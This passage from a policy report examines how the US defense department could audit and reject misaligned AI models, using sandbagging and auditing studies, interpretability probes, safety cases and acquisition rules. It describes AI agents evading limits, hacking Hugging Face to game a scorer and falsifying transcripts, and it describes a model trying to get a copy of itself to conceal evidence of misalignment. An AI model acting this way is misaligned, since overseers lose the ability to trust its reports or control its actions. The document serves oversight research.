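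Ten guesses is a lenient standard, though, because an official considering rejecting a model needs one accusation that withstands scrutiny. The benchmark also contains no sound models, so it doesn't measure how often the auditor would wrongly accuse one. However, the auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model working to a fixed limit, and stronger auditors might well do better.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit FAR.AI, tested whether auditors could identify models that hide what they can do, which researchers call sandbagging. One team prepared five models. Two did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. The auditing team, three or four people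 with 160 working hours between them, classified only one model correctly. It wrongly flagged all three models that did not sandbag and missed one of the two that did. Random guessing would have averaged two and a half correct answers.

The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, but they found that a sandbagging model performed at its full ability after they trained it on a single correct answer to a test question. This training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

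DoD may not always need proof that a model is sandbagging. If one round of training restores a model's full performance, a program could apply it to every model without determining which ones were sandbagging. But the tests in the auditing game had clear right answers, which strike plans often lack, and Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a password may be easier to restore than a model with its own reasons to underperform. They also ran only one auditing team against ten models, including five from a practice game. The models were made by people trying to fool the auditors, so accidental misalignment might be easier to find.

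### Examining a model's internal workings

As a model runs, it produces lists of numbers called activations, and researchers try to infer its internal state from them. A probe is a simple classifier trained to recognize one thing, such as deception, in the activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into features that people can label, such as "government regulation". Steering changes the activations to push the model toward some behavior. Researchers can also train a second model to describe the activations in plain language.

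If methods that read or change a model's activations were reliable, they would solve much of the problem of evaluation awareness, because a model can control what it writes more easily than how it computes. So far they have mostly produced leads. In *AuditBench*, these tools raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, but the auditor did slightly worse with them on models trained more strongly against confessing.

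In one case, a model had learned to be skeptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The auditor found this in 1 of 16 attempts using ordinary conversation. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which brought up features about AI governance and criticism of government, and in 15 with two tools that used only the model's words.

Auditors can also fail to understand the evidence they have. Another model cheated at programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. Its activations contained features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, a strong hint, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A human specialist might have recognized the hint, but few program offices employ one.

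In the sandbagging game, deception probes correctly flagged one model that was sandbagging, but their results were also thrown off by the odd behavior of some models that were not, which they wrongly flagged. The auditors found the results hard to trust. This would be a serious problem in a DoD review, because a program manager could reasonably ask why a probe result that the office's own experts doubt should make it give up a model that passed every test.

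Probes might also miss the planning model because nothing in its training required it to treat the warehouse plan as a lie. It may have learned only to judge plans as good or bad by whether they win approval, in which case a deception probe would have nothing to detect.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. It had turned off some safeguards to see their full abilities, and it ran them as autonomous agents without direct internet access. The agents communicated through an unauthorized message board, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model carried out most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part. The internal model was comparable in scale to Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

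#### What earlier evaluations had shown

Outside testers had found the right kind of problem in Sol but underestimated where it could lead. On June 26, METR reported the cheating, along with incidents that OpenAI had disclosed to it, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that this misconduct was so visible, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. On July 9, the day after agents set up the message board, Apollo Research reported in *Scheming research* that it had no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of "catastrophic scheming" than the comparison models.

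Neither evaluation covered the internal model. Earlier in the year, however, METR had examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a broader study. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without people's knowledge. That was a good forecast, though METR didn't predict which model would do it or when.

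OpenAI also had warnings of its own. OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes these:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cyber evaluation, and on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- On July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. They shut it down and fixed the weaknesses they knew of, and the evaluations resumed on July 7.
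- On July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, another alert led OpenAI to investigate. The next day it connected its agents to the attack.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice several signs and act on them. The responders in June found the source of a security alert but didn't treat it as evidence about the models' dispositions. DoD could easily repeat this mistake, because its security officials approve networks, its testers evaluate performance, and neither group is responsible for asking why a model keeps looking for ways around its limits.

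#### What investigators established afterwards

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work on its premises for six days in all. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) relied heavily on AI to read more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

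Investigators could establish a motive from the agents' reasoning. The agents wanted a passing score on tasks they couldn't solve, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assignment. An investigator with only the computer logs might have taken the attack for an attempt to steal answers, or for the work of human hackers.

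The agents behaved worse because they knew they were being evaluated. They believed a scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found successful small-scale falsification in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see, which is difficult to reconcile with that figure unless the two groups counted different things. Either way, DoD shouldn't treat an agent's record of its own actions as independent evidence, including the records of target selection that the Senate bill would require.

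OpenAI traced part of the cause to training. Its review of past reasoning found that cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task both became more common over the training runs behind the internal model. Some of those attempts had earned rewards. Impossible tasks made the problem worse. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22 percent), but those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones that agents discussed on the message board.

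Testers could deliberately assign impossible tasks. For example, a team could send the truck-hunting drones to a range with trucks but no launchers. A sound model would report no launchers, while a model that pursues confirmed kills would report launchers that weren't there. This trial is cheap, and it works because the model can't earn a good score honestly.

OpenAI believes it could now prevent a repeat. It estimates that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ordinary customers get. These are OpenAI's own estimates, made in hindsight, and the monitors targeted misconduct the company already understood. DoD can't assume the same drop, since its units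 would run models with their own instructions and tools.

The incident partly supports METR's optimism. The models were explicit about their deception, and investigators could reconstruct it. But nobody put the evidence together until another company had reported a break-in. METR had warned in its June evaluation that fewer visible problems in a later model might mean the model had learned to hide them. A few weeks after the investigators finished, OpenAI released Astra, which had fewer flags and less readable reasoning.

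METR now wants independent investigations that trace misconduct to the training that produced it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation could take weeks or months. DoD therefore could not count on finishing one within its 30-day window.

### The access each method needs

An auditor who can only talk to a model learns less than one who can read its reasoning or retrain it. DoD's public rules address some kinds of access but not others. The last column of this table is an interpretation of those rules, and an individual contract may give testers more or less access.

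| Access | Methods that need it | What laboratories have given outside testers | What a DoD tester gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Behavioral tests, audits by conversation | METR could query GPT-5.6 Sol, including a "railfree" version | Available wherever DoD runs the model, along with staff's real requests if DoD keeps them |
| Written reasoning | Monitoring for deception and cheating, counts of evaluation awareness | METR got Sol's raw reasoning; AISI got the Claude models' but not GPT-5's | Depends on the contract |
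| Weights and activations | Probes, steering, retraining | The audit experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues used an openly available model instead | DoD's AI test manual tells testers to seek the trained parameters, but it excludes generative AI |
| Training data and records | Tracing a disposition to its cause | Training was outside the scope of METR and Redwood's work, so OpenAI reviewed it alone | The same manual tells testers to seek the data, with the same exclusion |

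Government testers aren't guaranteed access, as AISI's experience with GPT-5 shows. DoD is a large customer and could bargain for more access, but its public dispute with Anthropic was mostly about how the department could use Claude and hardly touched on what its testers could inspect.

Written reasoning is probably the best thing for DoD to request first. METR received Sol's reasoning through an ordinary software connection, so a laboratory can share it without giving up its most valuable secret, the model's weights. With the reasoning from a few thousand strike plans, a DoD team could check whether the model moved an aim point and look for its motive.

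OpenAI monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools, but a laboratory may be unable to see what its model does on a classified network, just as Anthropic couldn't see directly how DoD used Claude. The laboratory's monitoring might therefore not cover strike planning. DoD would also need its own monitors, cleared staff to answer the alerts, and someone with the authority to stop the model while they investigate.

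## Grounds for rejecting a model over its dispositions

Several DoD officials can already stop a model, some without proving that anything is wrong with it. But none of their rules mentions a model's goals, so an official who distrusts a model has to justify stopping it under a rule written for budgets, hackers or missed deadlines.

### Who can say no

| Official | What the official decides | Grounds for refusal | Does "the model may have unacceptable goals" fit? |
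|---|---|---|---|
| Security authorizing official | Whether a system may run on DoD's networks | The security risk is too high | Yes, if the goals could lead the model to attack a network or leak data |
| Milestone decision authority | Whether a program moves to its next stage | A broad judgment of need, cost, performance and risk | Yes, as a risk to the program, but nothing makes the official consider it |
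| Contracting officer, before award | Which company gets the contract | The bid doesn't meet the announced requirements, or the company seems unable to perform | Only if the announcement asked for evidence about dispositions |
| Contracting officer, after award | Whether the contract continues | The company has failed to perform, or ending the contract serves the government's interest | Yes, as a reason why ending the contract serves that interest |
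| Senior reviewers under Directive 3000.09 | Whether an autonomous weapon goes ahead | The weapon doesn't meet the directive's conditions | Partly, and only for the weapon |
| Secretary of Defense, under the June 2026 memorandum | Whether DoD keeps its contracts with a company | The company's repeated conduct conflicts with the memorandum's policies | Not for a single model |

Before July 2026, most security staff would have found it strange to call a model's goals a security matter. Now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, an authorizing official can reasonably treat a tendency to get around limits as a security risk, much like an unpatched server, and reject the model or attach conditions such as no internet access. The official has much less to object to in the planning model from the earlier examples. It reads its assigned reports, writes a plan and touches nothing else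 on the network, so the warehouse plan harms the mission but not the computers.

The milestone decision authority has the widest discretion and could turn down a program on risk alone. But a command that opens a model through GenAI.mil may have no program with milestones, in which case no such official considers the model.

Contracting officers have to judge bids by the factors they announced, and a losing company can protest if they use others. An officer who is worried about a model's goals therefore mostly has to act before the bids arrive, for example by requiring the results of an alignment audit, and can then reject any bid that lacks them. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory rules on contracting as well as testing, so it might waive such a requirement if DoD made it a general policy.

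The government can end a contract "for convenience" even if the company has done nothing wrong. DoD then pays for the work already done. This is probably the simplest lawful way to drop a distrusted model, but it produces no finding about the model, so other offices that use it learn nothing from the termination.

In its June memorandum, the White House also ordered agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies. The order includes contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. One of those policies is that AI should be steerable and controllable, so the order might apply to a laboratory that kept supplying models it couldn't steer. But one misaligned model isn't a pattern, and it is hard to call a goal that the laboratory never noticed "conduct".

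Waivers of up to a year are available for purposes that include testing and evaluation, so DoD could drop a company and still study its model. This would be useful if nobody had worked out what was wrong with the model.

Nguyen and Horowitz assess the memorandum separately in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, reads its standard as requiring AI that DoD can cut off "the moment it goes wrong". He adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. The planning model goes wrong every week, and no one notices when it happens.

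### What the 2026 defense authorization act adds

Congress has created one ground for refusal that requires no testing. Section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act bars DoD from buying or using AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The Secretary can waive the ban case by case, for research and evaluation among other things. The rule is easy to apply because a company's nationality is usually a matter of record. However, it doesn't help officials identify misaligned models, since it excludes well-behaved Chinese models and admits misaligned American ones.

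Section 1513 directs DoD to write a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it buys, and then to build that framework into defense contract rules, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. A company that ignored the framework would give a contracting officer clear grounds to refuse its model, but those grounds would concern matters like who can access the model's weights, not the model's dispositions.

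#### The model-assessment framework

Section 1533 comes closest to a department-wide test of models. Its text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), sets up a team led by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, with members from the services, the combatant commands and the Pentagon's technology offices. DOT&E isn't on the list, though the Secretary can add others. These are the deadlines:

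| Deadline | What DoD must have done |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Set up the team |
| January 1, 2027 | Named organizations to lead on AI in particular areas of work |
| June 1, 2027 | Finished the assessment framework |
| January 1, 2028 | Assessed every major AI system with it |
| December 31, 2030 | Closed the team, having handed its duties to a successor |

The framework must include standards for performance, documentation of how developers built a model, testing procedures, compliance with ethical principles, and security requirements. These required elements do not include a model's goals or dispositions, but the team may add "such other elements" as it thinks appropriate, so it could require an alignment audit without new legislation. The team must also write procedures for using other agencies' assessments. If a civilian agency tested a model for deception, DoD could rely on that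 work instead of repeating it.

The section doesn't specify what happens to a system that does badly. The Secretary must assess it and brief Congress, but could then keep using it. The team must also design a process for the "review, and approval" of proposed uses, which is more likely to provide grounds for rejection because someone who approves uses can also turn them down.

Small, dangerous uses might escape the assessment. A major system must have at least 500 users in DoD a year and be tied to an important information system. GenAI.mil easily exceeds that number of users. A planning tool that 40 officers use to pick aim points wouldn't, unless DoD counted everyone who uses the underlying model for any purpose.

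#### The steering committee on advanced AI

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (AGORA, 2025) required DoD to form a committee of its most senior officials by April 1, 2026. The committee is to write policy for evaluating and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, up to artificial general intelligence, and to consider how people could override them. Its chairs are the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who both already have a role in the senior review of autonomous weapons.

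The committee makes policy and has no stated power to reject a particular model. It must submit a report to Congress by January 31, 2027, with a public version of the unclassified part. That report would be a natural place for a criterion on dispositions. The committee's authority expires on December 31, 2027, the day before DoD's deadline for assessing its major systems.

### How much a failed test proves

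Suppose one of these bodies does adopt a test for misalignment. The test is imperfect. It flags half of the misaligned models, and it also flags 5 percent of the sound ones by mistake. DoD has 2,000 candidate models, and 5 percent of them are misaligned. (It will never have that many, but the round numbers are easier to follow.)

| | Misaligned | Sound | Total | Chance that such a model is misaligned |
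|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 95 | 145 | 34% |
| Cleared | 50 | 1,805 | 1,855 | 2.7% |

A flagged model is almost 13 times as likely to be misaligned as a cleared one, so the test is informative. Still, a flagged model is more likely to be sound than misaligned.

How DoD should act on this result depends on who has the burden of proof and what standard they must meet. If DoD has to show that a model is probably misaligned, a 34 percent chance isn't enough, and the flagged model goes into service. If the laboratory has to show that the chance is below 1 percent, even a cleared model fails. Under either rule, officials would make the same decision without the test.

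The test matters only when the standard falls somewhere between 2.7 and 34 percent. One way to set the standard is by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *H* be the harm from fielding a misaligned model and *C* the cost of turning away a sound one. If *p* is the chance that the model is misaligned, refusing it is the better bet when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

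This works out to refusing a flagged model when *H* is more than 1.9 times *C*, and a cleared model when *H* is more than 36 times *C*. DoD should accept the model regardless of the test result if *H*/*C* is below 1.9, and refuse it regardless if *H*/*C* is above 36.

An assistant that drafts emails may well be in the low range, because a bad disposition would cause some embarrassment and losing a good tool would be a daily nuisance. A model that directs armed drones without a person choosing the targets could easily be above 36. A clean result on this test isn't enough for that job, and DoD would need either better evidence or a safeguard that reduces *H*. Most planning and targeting aids probably lie between the two, where the test is worth running. With eight vendors available, *C* is often small, which favors refusal.

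Nobody knows the real inputs. The detection rate of one half is similar to what the AI auditor in *AuditBench* managed with its better tools. The false-alarm rate is a guess. So is the share of misaligned candidates, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Share of candidates that are misaligned | Chance for a flagged model | Chance for a cleared model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 34% | 2.7% |
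| 20% | 71% | 12% |

Two officials who agree about everything a test did can still reach opposite decisions about a model it flagged if one thinks misalignment is rare and the other thinks it is common.

A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the original 5 percent, a model that both tests flag has about an 84 percent chance of being misaligned. But an odd habit like the one that misled auditors in the sandbagging game could easily set off both tests. A good second test would therefore work differently from the first, for example by examining the training records after a behavioral test flags the model.

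### Refusal without proof of bad intent

Two existing practices turn candidates away over their dispositions, and neither waits for proof that the candidate would do harm.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, didn't always accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which Jain didn't name, and calls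 the decision rare for a major developer.

OpenAI had the criterion, evidence and authority needed to reject a model. The criterion was whether the model stays within its authorization and reports honestly on its work. The evidence came from OpenAI's own tests, and because OpenAI owned the product, nobody could appeal its decision. Jain didn't have to claim that the model had bad goals or explain why it behaved as it did.

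The requirement that a model be no worse than the one it replaces is worth copying, because evaluators don't have to decide how much deception is acceptable in absolute terms. DoD could apply it by replaying old requests through both models. But GPT-6.1 Astra failed because its faults were visible, and a model that hid them better might have passed.

Rejecting GPT-6.1 Astra also disrupted OpenAI relatively little. The older Astra was still on sale, and the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, about seven weeks after it dropped 6.1 (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026)). A laboratory can retrain a model it has rejected, but DoD can only wait for the next version and try to determine whether the model's disposition has changed or only its test scores.

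The laboratory's decision whether to release a model also protects DoD, because the 30-day clock for adopting it starts only on release. OpenAI has a similar gate earlier in the process, an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. But these gates catch only what OpenAI looks for. A preference for targeting warehouses over batteries next to schools is a problem for a military customer, and few of OpenAI's other customers would ever run into it.

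#### Security clearances

Under Executive Order 12968 (1995), officials may grant access to classified information only when doing so is clearly consistent with national security, and they must resolve any doubt in favor of national security. The Supreme Court had taken the same view in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), saying that security clearance decisions should err, if they must, toward denial.

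Officials who decide on security clearances look for signs such as large unexplained debts, close ties to foreign governments, or lies on the application form. The government can refuse a clerk with gambling debts without accusing him of selling secrets, because it would rather lose a good clerk than take the chance. Under this standard, a model with a 34 percent chance of misalignment would be rejected. Even a 2.7 percent chance might look too high, since at that rate a workforce of a million would include 27,000 disloyal people.

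There are good reasons not to apply the whole security clearance system to models. Governments have caught enough spies to know that debt and resentment are warning signs, and an investigator can review twenty years of a person's life. Nobody yet has a comparable record of which signs in a model predict which kinds of misconduct, and a new model has no past to review. However, testers can put the same model through the same situation 10,000 times with small changes, which an investigator cannot do with a person.

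It is also easier to justify putting the burden on a laboratory than on a clerk. The government puts it on applicants even though a denial can end a person's career, whereas a refused laboratory loses sales and can come back with its next model. Unlike a bad clerk, who occupies one desk, a bad model may be at work in every command that licensed it. The argument is weaker where no other model can do the job, because a wrong refusal then deprives soldiers of something they need.

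Clearance applicants normally get written reasons and a chance to answer them. A laboratory should get the same, partly out of fairness and partly because it may know something that explains the test result.

### Objections to refusing models

Many engineers would say that limiting what a model can do is better than rejecting it. For example, a model that might attack networks can be denied access to them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar approach. A model built for long tasks misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sessions, and then restored limited access. If OpenAI had banned the model outright, it would have lost the use of the model and perhaps also what it learned from the failures.

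Limits work well when the danger lies in what a model does directly. For example, a separate system can keep a drone within a boundary regardless of the model's dispositions. Even so, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the Hugging Face break-in that nobody should rely on isolation alone for very capable models.

Limiting a model's permissions does much less when the danger lies in its advice. The planning model has almost no permissions to remove, because it only writes, and an officer with full authority carries out the plan. The only effective limit is to keep it away from strike planning, which means rejecting it for that use. Someone still has to decide that the doubts are serious enough, so a criterion is still needed. But a limited rejection does less harm if it is mistaken, so by the formula above, weaker evidence can justify it. It will often be sensible to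 bar a flagged model from work on aim points but let it keep writing emails.

Others argue that DoD doesn't need grounds for rejecting models because commanders answer for what their units do. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use and for protecting civil liberties "at every level of command". Horowitz, who used to run the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, thinks keeping humans responsible is the right approach to governing military AI, and notes that experts from both parties have argued for it for years. He worries about whether the people enforcing it will respect institutional checks.

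Accountability gives a commander a strong reason to be careful, but it doesn't help the commander identify which of two confidently presented plans contains a false aim point. The officer who approved the warehouse strike would answer for it afterwards, even though he had read the evidence, as a careful officer does. Accountability probably works better one step earlier, on the person who accepted the model. An official who has to sign a statement that a model is fit for strike planning has a reason to ask the laboratory awkward questions. It also seems fair to let commanders refuse to use a model if they must answer for its work.

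The worry about politics is harder to answer. An administration could use the phrase "unacceptable goals" against any company it dislikes, and the fight over Claude showed how quickly a disagreement over contract terms can turn into a claim about what a company has put into its model. Imperfect tests make this easier because they also flag sound models, which made up 95 of the 145 flagged in the example. An official who enforced flags only against unfriendly companies could eventually exclude almost any company and cite a real test result each time.

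DoD could reduce the risk with a few rules. It could publish the criterion before it tests any model, define it by behavior ("reports a false target position when a reviewer is unlikely to check") instead of values, and give every flagged model the same next step, such as a second test by people outside the program. A refusal could lapse when the laboratory releases a new version. The drawbacks are that laboratories would know what to train for and that the criterion would miss any behavior DoD didn't anticipate. The rules are probably still worthwhile, because an official with unlimited power to reject models for their goals would be dangerous even if some of the rejections were right.

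### Safety cases

Another approach is to ask the laboratory for a safety case and judge that. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures kill people have long used them. The builder states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. A reviewer who finds a claim without good evidence can send the whole case back without having to prove that the system is dangerous.

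OpenAI proposed something similar for its own industry on September 28, 2026, the same day as the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability adds complexity.

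The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of the proposed measures. Developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, and should keep automatic graders from seeing a model's written reasoning. They should store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter later. Such records would have been useful in July, when agents tried to falsify theirs. Developers should also track how often a model recognizes tests and set thresholds that block further progress, which amounts to a numerical rule for stopping a model because of something it tends to do.

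The guidelines cover training but not deployment, so DoD couldn't use them to determine whether a model is fit for planning strikes. They do cover the stage that DoD is least able to investigate itself. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

#### Letting outsiders check the claims

A laboratory that writes its own safety case has an incentive to find it convincing. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get access to things like unfinished models, training data and monitoring systems, and that OpenAI linked the arrangement to its commitments under the White House accord it signed with other companies in September.

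Apollo's part looks a lot like a safety case about dispositions. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will spend four months checking four claims about "subversion", meaning a model's working covertly against its developers' intentions:

1. Training did not reward it.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
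4. If a model did reason its way toward it, OpenAI would be able to detect that.

Apollo will publish its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavorable. The same post welcomes the choice of evaluators but criticizes the terms, which fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September.

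#### A safety case for strike planning

DoD could ask for a case of its own. For the planning model, the main claim might be that the model gives a target's true position even when a false one would win approval faster. The laboratory would have to support that claim with training records showing that the people who graded the model's plans knew where the targets were. DoD's testers would add paired plans with and without a school nearby. The case could also include a rule that somebody confirms the position from a source the model hasn't touched. If that rule were strict enough, the case might hold up even with weak evidence about the model's goals, because the argument is about the safety of the whole arrangement.

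A case is valid only for the use it describes. One written for office work would not cover the officer who asked his email assistant for a strike plan. This limit is useful because it gives DoD a written boundary to enforce.

Safety cases fit the 30-day rule better than long audits do. The laboratory writes its part before release, and DoD spends the month checking it. But this requires reviewers who can spot a weak argument, and both the Responsible AI Division and the test office are short of staff.

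A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. Britain's Royal Air Force had one for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when a fire destroyed a Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 and killed all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe and so missed the danger. People preparing a safety case for a model that two million people already use every week could easily make the same assumption.

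DoD can require safety cases without a new law. A contracting officer can ask for one in a contract announcement. The section 1533 team can add the requirement to its framework, since the framework already has to cover documentation of how developers built a model. The steering committee could recommend safety cases in January.

Under such a requirement, a reviewer of the planning model's case might notice that the laboratory had no evidence about what its graders knew. She could refuse the model for strike planning on that ground alone and let it continue summarizing reports. She wouldn't have to mention the model's goals, and the laboratory would know exactly what evidence to supply.
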